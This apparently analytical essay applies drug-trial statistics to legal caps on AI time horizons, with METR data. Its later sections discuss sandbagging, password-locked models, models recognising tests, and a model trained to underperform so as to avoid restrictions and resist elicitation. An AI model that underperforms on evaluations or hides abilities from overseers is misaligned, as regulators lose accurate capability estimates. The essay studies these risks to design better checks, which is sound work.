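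Companies also struggle to prove that a product is safe in general, because that claim covers every harm it might cause, and a single serious one would disprove it. The diabetes trials could rule out a large increase in heart attacks and strokes, but they weren't designed to rule out every rare side effect. Regulators make the proof manageable by naming a particular harm and setting a limit for it. A cap on the time horizon would do the same for AI systems, but a system could comply with it and still be dangerous in a way the time horizon doesn't measure.

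## How would the test work for an AI time horizon?

Let *h* be a system's true 50% time horizon and *L* the legal limit. For a cap with no lower limit, the hypotheses are:

H₀: *h* ≥ *L*

H₁: *h* < *L*

The developer has to reject H₀, the presumption that the horizon is at or above the limit. Errors in a horizon are roughly proportional to its length, so the test works on logarithms, as it does for AUC in a drug study. If ĥ is the estimated horizon and SE is the standard error of its natural logarithm, the test statistic is:

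z = (ln *L* − ln ĥ) / SE

This is Schuirmann's t₂, the half of TOST that rules out "too high". At a 5% false-pass rate, the system passes if z is greater than 1.645, which is the same as requiring:

ĥ × exp(1.645 × SE) < *L*

The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound. A system with an estimate of three hours and a standard error of 0.3 has an upper bound of about 4.9 hours, so it would pass under an eight-hour limit but fail under a four-hour one.

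### From task results to an upper bound

To evaluate a system, METR first uses a small practice set of tasks to choose the system's tools and prompts. It then has the system attempt each task in a larger test set six times, checks the attempts for cheating and calculates a success rate for each task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit the S-shaped curve from the first section, which predicts a probability of success, *p*, for each task from its human time. As METR explains in a 2026 analysis of its own method, it looks for the values of *h* and the slope *β* that maximise this sum over all tasks:

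Σ *w* × [*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the sum is largest when the predictions are close to the observed success rates. The weight *w* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family (a group of similar tasks), so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The suite has about 80 families.

Once METR has *h* and *β*, it can calculate the horizon at any success rate *q*:

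*q* horizon = *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is *h*. At 80% it equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). A shallower curve puts the two horizons further apart. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.81.

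METR gets its confidence interval from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling the data. In each round, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then refits the curve to get a new horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of these horizons forms the interval. Because METR resamples families and tasks as well as attempts, it avoids treating repeated attempts at one task as independent evidence.

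A regulator who compares the upper end of METR's 95% interval with the limit is running a one-sided test with a 2.5% false-pass rate. That rate is approximate because a bootstrap only resamples tasks already in the suite, so the interval doesn't account for tasks unlike them.

The interval describes how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind, so it suits a law about what a system can do rather than how it scored on one set of tasks. However, METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

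### What the test would have decided

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It gives estimates on both the old and new suites. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly afterwards, and its interval is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The table below applies the 2.5% test in both directions at three possible limits. It is a historical exercise, because newer systems have overtaken all the ones listed.

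| System and suite | Estimate | 95% interval | 2-hour limit | 8-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, original suite | 1h 54m | 56m to 3h 35m | Undetermined | Shown below | Shown below |
| GPT-5, expanded suite | 3h 34m | 1h 57m to 8h 00m | Undetermined | Undetermined | Shown below |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4h 49m | 1h 50m to 21h 8m | Undetermined | Undetermined | Shown below |
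| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded suite | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | Shown above | Undetermined | Shown below |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded suite | About 12h | 5.3h to 66h | Shown above | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The upper end of GPT-5's interval is eight hours to the nearest minute, the same as the threshold, so a fraction of a minute would decide whether it passes. With a 5% false-pass rate, its upper bound would be about seven hours and it would pass. The bootstrap also resamples at random, so the ends of an interval move a little from one run to the next. METR's release gives the original interval for Opus 4.5 as 110 to 1,268 minutes in one table and 104 to 1,285 in another, presumably for this reason. A regulator would have to specify a large number of resampling rounds to stop developers from rerunning the calculation until their system passed.

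The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how better evidence can help a developer. On the expanded suite, the model's estimated horizon rose, but its upper bound fell from 21 hours to 12. The developer could then have proved compliance with a limit of, say, 15 hours, which it couldn't have done with the earlier data. A regulator could also have used the new evidence to prove that the model's horizon was above two hours.

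The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to five and a half times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to a suite that the newest systems had nearly exhausted. To set an upper bound on a system's horizon, evaluators need tasks that it mostly fails, and the expanded suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. A suite of tasks the system can do can show that its horizon is above a limit, but not that it is below one. So a rule that presumes systems are above the limit needs many tasks longer than the limit, while a rule with the opposite presumption can work without them.

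By May 2026 the suite had reached that point. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite could still test whether a system was below an eight-hour limit, but not a 24-hour limit, at least for systems close to that limit.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the range in November 2026 with much longer tasks, though the title of their update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that, on the new measurements, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a horizon of 40 hours and the interval runs from half to twice the estimate, it would span 20 to 80 hours.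 The test would show that the system is above an eight-hour limit but would be inconclusive for a 24-hour limit. The system could pass only if the limit were higher than 80 hours.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. If evaluators counted many such tasks towards the horizon, the estimate would fall even if the system were just as good at writing code or breaking into computers. A developer would therefore have a reason to argue for including more of these tasks.

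### A 50% limit or an 80% limit?

A statute has to name a success rate, and 80% sounds more natural than 50%, since few people would call a system capable of something it fails half the time. But limits set at the two rates may be equivalent. METR's usual method gives each system its own slope, but METR found that a single slope shared by all systems predicted held-out results better. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data for 26 systems and found that the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. If that slope were GPT-5's, a limit of eight hours at 50% would be equivalent to a limit of about an hour and a half at 80%.

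Separate slopes can also lower a system's estimated horizon when its performance improves. METR took Opus 4.6's data and replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Under a ten-hour limit on the 50% horizon, a rule based on point estimates would have banned the original system and allowed the strictly better one. A regulator therefore has good reason to require a shared slope, whichever success rate it picks.

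The best argument for setting the limit on the 80% horizon is that it would remain measurable for longer as systems improve. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was near the upper end of the suite's task lengths, where tasks are scarce and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. Its 80% horizon was a little over an hour, a length at which METR had many more tasks.

But a shorter limit can have a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI systems rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but barely changes between about two and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, a tiny gain in ability moves the horizon a long way, so the horizon is a poor guide to ability. A two-hour limit at 50% would be safely above the stretch, but the equivalent limit at 80%, with GPT-5's slope, would be about 22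 minutes, which is inside it.

The likely direction of error is another reason to use the 50% horizon. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. So if METR's usual curve is wrong, its 50% figures are probably too high and its 80% figures too low. The purpose of presuming that systems are above the limit is to avoid certifying dangerous ones, and an estimate that is too low could lead to that mistake.

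METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. For a regulator worried about misuse, low success rates on longer tasks may be more relevant. With GPT-5's slope, a system whose 50% horizon is exactly at an eight-hour limit would still succeed on about 21% of 40-hour tasks and 10% of 120-hour tasks. Those odds might be enough for someone who could try repeatedly and would lose little by failing. Repeated attempts would help less than the percentages suggest, because a system that fails a task once often fails it every time. Still, a regulator who sets a 50% limit should choose the number of hours with those longer tasks in mind.

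### How far below the limit must a system be?

Opus 4.1's upper bound was 215 minutes and its estimate was 114. Dividing the gap between their logarithms by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.32. This table shows how often a system measured with that precision would pass an eight-hour limit at a 5% false-pass rate:

| True horizon | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Over 99% |
| 3 hours | 92% |
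| 4 hours | 69% |
| 6 hours | 22% |
| 8 hours | 5% |
| 10 hours | 1% |
| 16 hours | Under 0.01% |

The test is very good at stopping systems well above the limit, but it also fails systems that are within the limit. A system with a six-hour horizon would fail more than three-quarters of the time.

For a 90% chance of passing, the true horizon has to satisfy:

ln(*L* / *h*) = (1.645 + 1.28) × 0.32 ≈ 0.95

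That makes *h* about 39% of the limit, or just over three hours if the limit is eight hours. At a 2.5% false-pass rate, *h* would be about 35% of the limit.

The gap between 39% and 100% of the limit is about 1.4 doublings. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a frontier developer would cross that gap in about five months, so the rule would start to bind about five months before the typical frontier system reached the limit. At the 196-day doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, crossing the same gap would have taken about nine months. Five months is a long time in a commercial race, but a fairly modest delay if the limit marks a serious danger.

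A regulator could offset this by raising the limit. With a limit of about 21 hours, a system with an eight-hour horizon would pass nine times in ten. But some systems with horizons between eight and 21 hours would also pass, so raising the limit makes sense only if 21 hours is acceptable as the real limit.

Precision varies a lot from system to system. Suppose that each system's true horizon equals its estimate. The lowest limit that it would have a 90% chance of passing, again at a 5% false-pass rate, is then:

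| System | Estimate | Standard error | Lowest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, expanded suite | 2h 1m | 0.26 | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original suite | 1h 54m | 0.32 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, expanded suite | 5h 20m | 0.42 | 18 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, expanded suite | About 12h | 0.87 | About 150 hours |

The last figure is a rough extrapolation, because a suite whose longest task takes 30 hours provides little evidence about horizons near 150 hours. Still, as systems' horizons approached the length of the suite's longest tasks, their developers would have needed an increasingly large gap between the horizon and the limit. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was six times o3's, but the limit it could reliably meet was about 35 times o3's.

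Evaluators can reduce the standard error by adding tasks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, provided the new tasks come from new families and are of useful lengths. For a system at 80% of the limit to pass nine times in ten, the standard error would have to fall from 0.32 to about 0.08, which would take around 18 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,000 instead of 170. Running more attempts at the existing tasks wouldn't reduce the error enough, since most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

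Long tasks require many hours of human work because people have to do them too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four people attempt a task. At that rate, timing 100 tasks of 24 hours each would take 9,600 hours of skilled work, or about five years for one person. For 29% of the tasks in the expanded suite, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. An estimate takes less work, but it replaces a measurement with a judgement in the range of task lengths where a limit would need the best data.

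A law could avoid much of this problem by defining the horizon as performance on one named set of tasks. The choice of tasks would then no longer count as a source of error, leaving only the variation between runs. METR has some evidence of how large that variation is. When it switched to new testing software, it retested five systems on the same tasks, and the estimates moved by 5% to 35%, though the software may have caused part of that. These changes are small compared with intervals that span a factor of two in each direction. But the law would then cap a score on a few hundred tasks, and the developer would have proved nothing about the other work the system can do.

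### How much of the drug method carries over?

The presumption, the one-sided test and the confidence bound all transfer easily. So does fixing the rules before anyone sees the data, though for a horizon the rules have to cover the analysis as well as the limit. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Under an eight-hour limit, a regulator who looked only at point estimates would have failed the system with one set of tasks and passed it with the other. Both estimates are inside the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a rule based on the upper bound is much less sensitive to such changes. METR found that most reasonable changes to the analysis also stay inside the intervals.

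The 80–125% limits used for drugs are too narrow for a time horizon measured as precisely as Opus 4.1's. At that precision, the 90% interval runs from 59% to 170% of the estimate, which is 0.53 on either side on the log scale. The drug limits allow only 0.223. Evaluators would need nearly six times as many tasks for the interval to fit, even if the estimate were exactly in the middle of the limits.

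Drug companies get their precision from the crossover design, which cancels most of the differences between volunteers. In the earlier example, 24 volunteers were enough for a standard error of 0.057, less than a fifth of METR's standard error with 170 tasks. A test against a fixed number of hours has no second product, so the differences between tasks don't cancel.

Comparisons between AI systems can recover some of that advantage. When METR changed its testing software, the old and new intervals for GPT-4o, 4 to 18 minutes and 3 to 12 minutes, overlapped heavily, but a paired test that compared the two sets of scores task by task found a statistically significant difference. A rule that limits a new model's horizon to at most 25% above a reference model's might therefore need far fewer tasks than an equally tight rule about absolute hours.

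The other obstacle is deciding what population the tasks represent. In a drug study, regulators have a fairly clear idea of how the healthy adults who volunteer relate to the patients who will take the drug. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon as the task length at which a system's average success rate, over tasks of that length from a stated population, equals the chosen percentage. The same system therefore has a different horizon if the population changes. When METR moved to the expanded suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A regulator would need such a rule, because a system with an eight-hour horizon on one suite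 could have a horizon of five or 12 hours on the next.

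## How could a system above the limit pass the test?

The false-pass rate accounts only for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts at them go. The calculation assumes that a large enough evaluation of the same kind would give the system's true horizon. If the method makes horizons look too short for some other reason, a larger evaluation would still underestimate the horizon, and the confidence interval would not reflect this error.

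Suppose a system's true horizon is exactly eight hours, the legal limit, and the test has a 5% false-pass rate. The table shows how often the system would pass if the method understated every horizon by the same factor. One column uses METR's standard error for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.32. The other uses 0.08, which is precise enough to let lawful systems get close to the limit.

| How much the method understates horizons | Chance of passing, standard error 0.32 | Chance of passing, standard error 0.08 |
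|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 5% |
| By a factor of 1.1 | 9% | 32% |
| By a factor of 1.28 | 19% | 93% |
| By a factor of 1.47 | 33% | Almost 100% |
| By a factor of 2.3 | 83% | Almost 100% |

If the evaluation method is biased in the system's favor, adding tasks makes the problem worse. More tasks narrow the confidence interval, which removes the room that a wide interval happens to leave for some bias. A developer who pays for a very precise evaluation with such a method is almost certain to have an unlawful system pass.

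### Whose hours?

The last three factors in the table come from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times behind METR's horizons. METR's averages leave out the people who failed a task. If two people finish a task in six hours and two others give up after ten, the recorded time is six hours, though the task would take a typical skilled person longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI systems' horizons by 28–47%. A system with a six-hour horizon under METR's method would then have a horizon of 7.7 to 8.8 hours.

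The factor of 2.3 applies to a more extreme case, in which the people METR timed were all faster, or all slower, than the workers the law refers to, by about as much as skilled people typically differ from one another. A difference in who gets recruited doesn't average out over many tasks, as random differences between people mostly do. METR's stronger recruits may also have taken the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

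Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the most capable systems. To estimate by how much, METR added noise to the task times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% fall.

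If both corrections were right and could be multiplied together, they would nearly cancel. A 30% cut followed by an increase of 28–47% would leave a horizon at 90–103% of its original value. That is mildly reassuring about METR's published figures, but a regulator couldn't rely on the corrections cancelling, because the uncertainty in each one is larger than their net effect.

A developer allowed to commission its own human timings could also manipulate the result. Halving the human time for every task halves every system's horizon, so a developer could hire exceptionally fast people and cut a system's measured horizon from ten hours to five without changing the system. It could even defend the choice, because METR warns on its time-horizon page that its recruits probably take longer than professionals doing the same work in their own jobs, since the recruits arrive without knowing the project.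 A statute that uses the term "skilled human" would have to specify whether it means a new hire or someone who has worked on the code for years.

A regulator could build in an allowance for bias by multiplying the upper confidence bound by a fixed factor before comparing it with the limit. With a standard error of 0.32 and an eight-hour limit, a system passes without an allowance if its estimate is below 4.7 hours. An allowance of 1.47 would lower that to 3.2 hours, and an allowance of 2.3 to about two. The false-pass rate would then stay at or below 5% for any bias up to the allowance. Developers would have to keep their systems further below the limit, and extra testing could not eliminate that gap.

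### From difficulty to hours

To convert the tasks a system completes into a number of hours, evaluators need to know how a task's difficulty for an AI system rises with the time it takes people. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises as human time goes from two to 30 minutes.

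The correction mattered most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. An error in the assumed curve can therefore shift an estimate by more than the interval allows for.

Nobody would cap horizons at ten minutes, so the flat stretch matters mainly as a warning about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the longest current tasks. If it levelled off between eight and 40 hours, a system just under an eight-hour cap might do nearly as well on 40-hour tasks as on eight-hour ones, and a small update could raise its horizon from under eight hours to over 40. The cap would still separate weaker systems from stronger ones, but "below eight hours" would wrongly suggest that the system was far from being able to do a week's work.

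Their analysis also produced an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996). METR's figures therefore seem to rank systems well even where their meaning in hours is doubtful. A regulator could avoid the conversion by setting the limit on the ability score, but legislators would then have to vote on a number with no everyday meaning.

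Even the definition of an 80% limit is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that "80% success on one-hour tasks" could refer to a one-hour task of average difficulty or to a one-hour task picked at random. The two differ because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and these lower the average success rate. In Moss's model, the two definitions give the same answer at 50% but differ by about a factor of ten at 80%.

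A METR researcher replied with figures for one recent system, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on the average-difficulty definition, five minutes on the random-task definition and 42 minutes by METR's own method. Under a one-hour cap, the system would pass on the last two. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition was the right one. But the statistician had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for leading systems about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter than METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in guesses of how long tasks take humans as real differences in difficulty.

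Separate slopes can have the same perverse effect with an 80% limit as with a 50% one. METR acknowledges that a system that gets better at long, difficult tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

### Does an eight-hour limit keep its meaning in other kinds of work?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks outside METR's usual software and research tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. Horizons were growing exponentially in those domains too, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a six-hour horizon in software could have one of a few minutes in one field and several days in another.

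A regulator could respond by setting a separate test suite and limit for each field that matters. Requiring a system to pass all of them, as generic drugs must pass on both AUC and Cmax, wouldn't raise the false-pass rate, but more systems that are within the limits would fail.

In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. METR found little correlation between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how often AI systems succeed at them. Nguyen and Fithian cite similar results from Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of paid work, and suggest that something other than human time may be the best measure for robotics. Where the correlation is weak, a system's time horizon can double without the system becoming noticeably better at anything, and a cap in hours restricts very little that matters.

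Even within software and research, benchmark tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while real work depends on earlier conversations and other people's opinions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the frontier in September 2026, Naam projected 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google.

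The gap is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate. The benchmark figure was converted from a different index rather than measured by METR, and the tasks that staff hand to an AI system may include some that nobody could complete as written. The gap's importance also depends on the danger. If a cap is meant to slow the automation of research, a benchmark that overstates what AI systems can do makes the cap stricter than it looks. Breaking into a computer network is more like the benchmark tasks, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked. A regulator who discounted the horizon by a factor of 30 because office work is messy would also be applying that discount to hacking.

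### When carelessness helps the applicant

All of these errors could occur even when the system performs as well as it can. An evaluation can also fail to bring out the system's full ability.

Drug trials have the same weakness. Suppose 3% of patients have a stroke on an established drug, 6% on a new one and 8% on neither. The new drug is worse by three percentage points, which exceeds a non-inferiority margin of two. Now suppose the trial is badly run and 40% of patients in both groups never take their tablets. The stroke rates become 5.0% and 6.8%, the difference shrinks to 1.8 points, and the new drug will pass as non-inferior if the trial is large enough. Because missed tablets shrink the difference between the groups, they help a company pass a non-inferiority trial, although they would hurt its chances in a trial meant to show that its drug beats a placebo.

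A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) requires assay sensitivity before a finding of non-inferiority can count as evidence that a drug works.

Evaluators of a capped AI system would face the same temptation. Besides choosing tools and prompts that suit the system, METR repairs broken tasks, restarts runs that crash and checks whether the system had a large enough budget of tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). Skipping any of these steps would tend to lower the measured horizon. A developer advertising its product would therefore want them done, but one trying to get under a cap would both avoid the work and get a lower result by skipping them. The check for cheating also needs scrutiny, because an evaluator who is too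 quick to call a success a cheat turns it into a failure.

A system above the limit wouldn't need many extra failures to pass. If a regulator fixes the slope of the curve in advance, a system's estimated horizon depends only on how many tasks it completes, after weighting for families of similar tasks. Suppose 228 equally weighted tasks are spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, and the slope is GPT-5's. Eleven extra failures would then halve an eight-hour estimate. A system with a true horizon of 16 hours should almost never pass a test with an eight-hour limit, but it could pass with about 17 extra failures.

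Under a cap, a developer could try to pass by training its system to fail the test's public tasks, whereas the usual worry is that developers will train on such tasks to raise their scores. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is lower when these are excluded, and METR traced nearly all of the drop to a handful of long research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

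### How heart studies show they could have found the problem

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the time on an electrocardiogram from the start of the heart's electrical activation to its recovery. A longer interval can lead to a fatal heart rhythm, so companies run a "thorough QT study" to show that a drug doesn't lengthen it enough to worry about. The drug passes if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds.

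An effect that small is easy to miss, because the interval lasts several hundred milliseconds and its measured length varies with heart rate and with where the reader of the trace decides that a wave ends. A poorly run study would tend to find no effect. So volunteers receive a placebo, the new drug at a normal dose and a high one, and a positive control, which is a drug already known to lengthen the interval. The control is nearly always the antibiotic moxifloxacin. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, its purpose is to show that the study can detect a change of about 5 milliseconds, the level at which regulators start to be concerned.

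| New drug | Positive control | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 10 ms | Effect detected | The drug has no effect of concern |
| Upper bound below 10 ms | Effect not detected | Nothing, because the study might have missed an effect |
| Upper bound of 10 ms or more | Effect detected | An effect of concern remains possible |

An ordinary upper bound lacks the middle row. A study can produce a narrow interval close to zero because the drug is harmless or because something went wrong with the measurements, and only the positive control can distinguish the two.

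If a control drug were known to lengthen the QT interval by 50 milliseconds, its effect would show up in almost any study, so detecting it would prove very little about whether the study could detect a smaller one. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new ways of reading electrocardiograms, which companies should validate by testing whether they can detect effects near the threshold of concern.

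The FDA also describes how continuous recorders replaced the older machines on carts without any formal validation, because studies that used the recorders kept detecting the positive control drug. Positive controls would be useful in the same way in AI evaluation, where the best tools and prompts change every few months and nobody can write a lasting rule about which to use.

Researchers have to adjust the QT interval for heart rate, and different formulas can give conflicting results on the same data. In its guidance, the FDA wants companies to choose the formula before the analysis and to switch formulas only if the first one fails criteria they also set beforehand. A regulator could apply the same rule to the choice of time-horizon curve.

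### What would moxifloxacin be for an AI system?

The obvious candidate is an older AI system whose horizon is already known to be above the limit. Evaluators would test it with the same tasks, tools and scoring as the new system. If the older system's measured horizon were too low, the evaluation would be void.

With today's precision, a control near the limit would often fail even when the test was working properly. With an eight-hour limit and a standard error of 0.32, evaluators could show that a system was above the limit only if its estimate exceeded 13.5 hours. A control with a true horizon of ten hours would exceed that about one time in six. Its true horizon would have to be about 20 hours to give it a nine-in-ten chance, which makes it a much less sensitive check than moxifloxacin. Evaluators could do better by comparing the older system's results with its own earlier results, task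 by task. That would reveal broken tasks, faulty tools or a token budget that was too small.

An older system used as a control would reveal much less about whether the evaluators had got the best out of the new system. In a QT study, the new drug and the control act on the same kind of volunteer, and the same machine records both. In an AI evaluation, the system is both the product being tested and the test subject. Tools that suit one developer's models may suit another's badly, so the older system could score as expected while the new one did badly because the format was unfamiliar.

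Regulators of heart drugs sometimes let a company omit the positive control if it has tested the drug at blood levels far enough above those patients will experience, because an effect too small to see at the normal dose should be visible at a much higher one. For an AI system, a high dose would mean far more computing time, better tools and more training than any likely user would supply. If ten times the token budget barely changed the horizon, the ordinary budget probably wasn't limiting the system's performance. This requirement is sensible and costs fairly little for short tasks, but it works only if the system uses the extra resources, and a system that was deliberately underperforming might not.

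### Planting an ability and trying to find it

Researchers can create a closer equivalent of moxifloxacin by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether evaluators recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they knew exactly how much ability there was to recover without it.

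Training the locked models on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability. It could also release abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers could only score the model's own answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) still often worked, but the methods became unreliable without good demonstrations.

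That last condition is hard to meet for a time-horizon limit. A skilled person needs a full day to produce one demonstration of an eight-hour task. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model that fails every attempt at a long task provides none. Evaluators would therefore find it easiest to recover hidden ability on short tasks, which matter least to the limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set up a harder version as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. One team prepared five models, training some to underperform in certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably work out which ones were sandbagging. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Changing the prompts didn't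 reliably bring out the missing ability either.

Training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked much better, and consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That ambiguity matters less to a regulator enforcing a cap than it did to the contestants. The law would concern what the system can do, so the regulator could use the score after training. If one demonstration raises an honest model's performance, a user could supply that demonstration too. But heavier training can teach a model something new, and a developer could then fairly object that the evaluators had built a more capable system than the one it wanted to sell.

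These methods suggest a workable control. The developer gives the regulator several copies of its new model, some with a lock that makes them perform like a system with a two-hour horizon. The evaluators don't know which copies are locked, and their results count only if they bring every copy up to the same horizon. Because the copies come from the new model itself, this tests whether the evaluators' methods work on that model, which an older reference system can't do. However, the target is the best score anyone has obtained from the unlocked model. If that score is below what the model can do, the evaluators can reach it with every copy and still underestimate the model.

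### A system that can recognise the test

Trials usually keep patients from knowing which treatment they are taking, because people who expect a benefit are more likely to report one. The FDA also recommends that the people reading electrocardiograms in a QT study not know which volunteer, time or treatment each recording comes from. Evaluators of AI systems could similarly remove a system's name before anyone reviews its work. Keeping the system from knowing that it is being tested is much harder, because it has to read a task to attempt it, and the task may reveal that it is a test.

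In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to judge which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The people in the comparison reached 92%. Many newer and more capable models have come out since.

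Features such as complete instructions and an automatic check at the end make METR's tasks easy to score, but they also make the tasks less like ordinary work. More realistic tasks would help, but they would lack the clear success criteria that the horizon depends on.

A model may notice that a task is artificial and still do its best, as most people do in exams. The greater concern for a cap is a system that recognises tests and does badly only on them, because it could pass at four hours and still work at 16 hours in real use. A system that always did badly would be of no use to anyone.

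METR looked for strategic underperformance in GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it used an AI system to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out while working, and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could have made the results misleading, and the answers increased its confidence. METR added that the approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

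The same review caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks. This accidental positive control shows that the reviewer could spot misconduct when GPT-5 wrote about it, but not that the reviewer could spot underperformance that left no trace in the writing. The checklist has a different limit, because it can uncover only what the developer knows, and a developer may not know that its model is deliberately underperforming.

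A model that learned during training to underperform, perhaps because high scores lead to restrictions, would differ from a password-locked model in ways that no planted control can reproduce. Researchers choose what a locked model hides and how, and can use the password afterwards to check whether they found it all. They have no password for a model whose underperformance arose in training. Such a model might fail only some of the long tasks, so that its results looked like those of an ordinary weaker system. It might also avoid the successful attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and so resist the training that restores a simple locked model's performance.

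This difficulty doesn't arise with moxifloxacin because regulators understand why its effect resembles that of a dangerous new drug. Both drugs lengthen the QT interval on an electrocardiogram, whatever their chemistry, and neither can behave differently because someone is measuring. Evaluators who recovered the hidden ability in 20 out of 20 locked models could say with 95% confidence that they would miss fewer than about 14% of models locked in that way, but they would have no figure for models that hide an ability in some other way.

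## What have past claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability shown?

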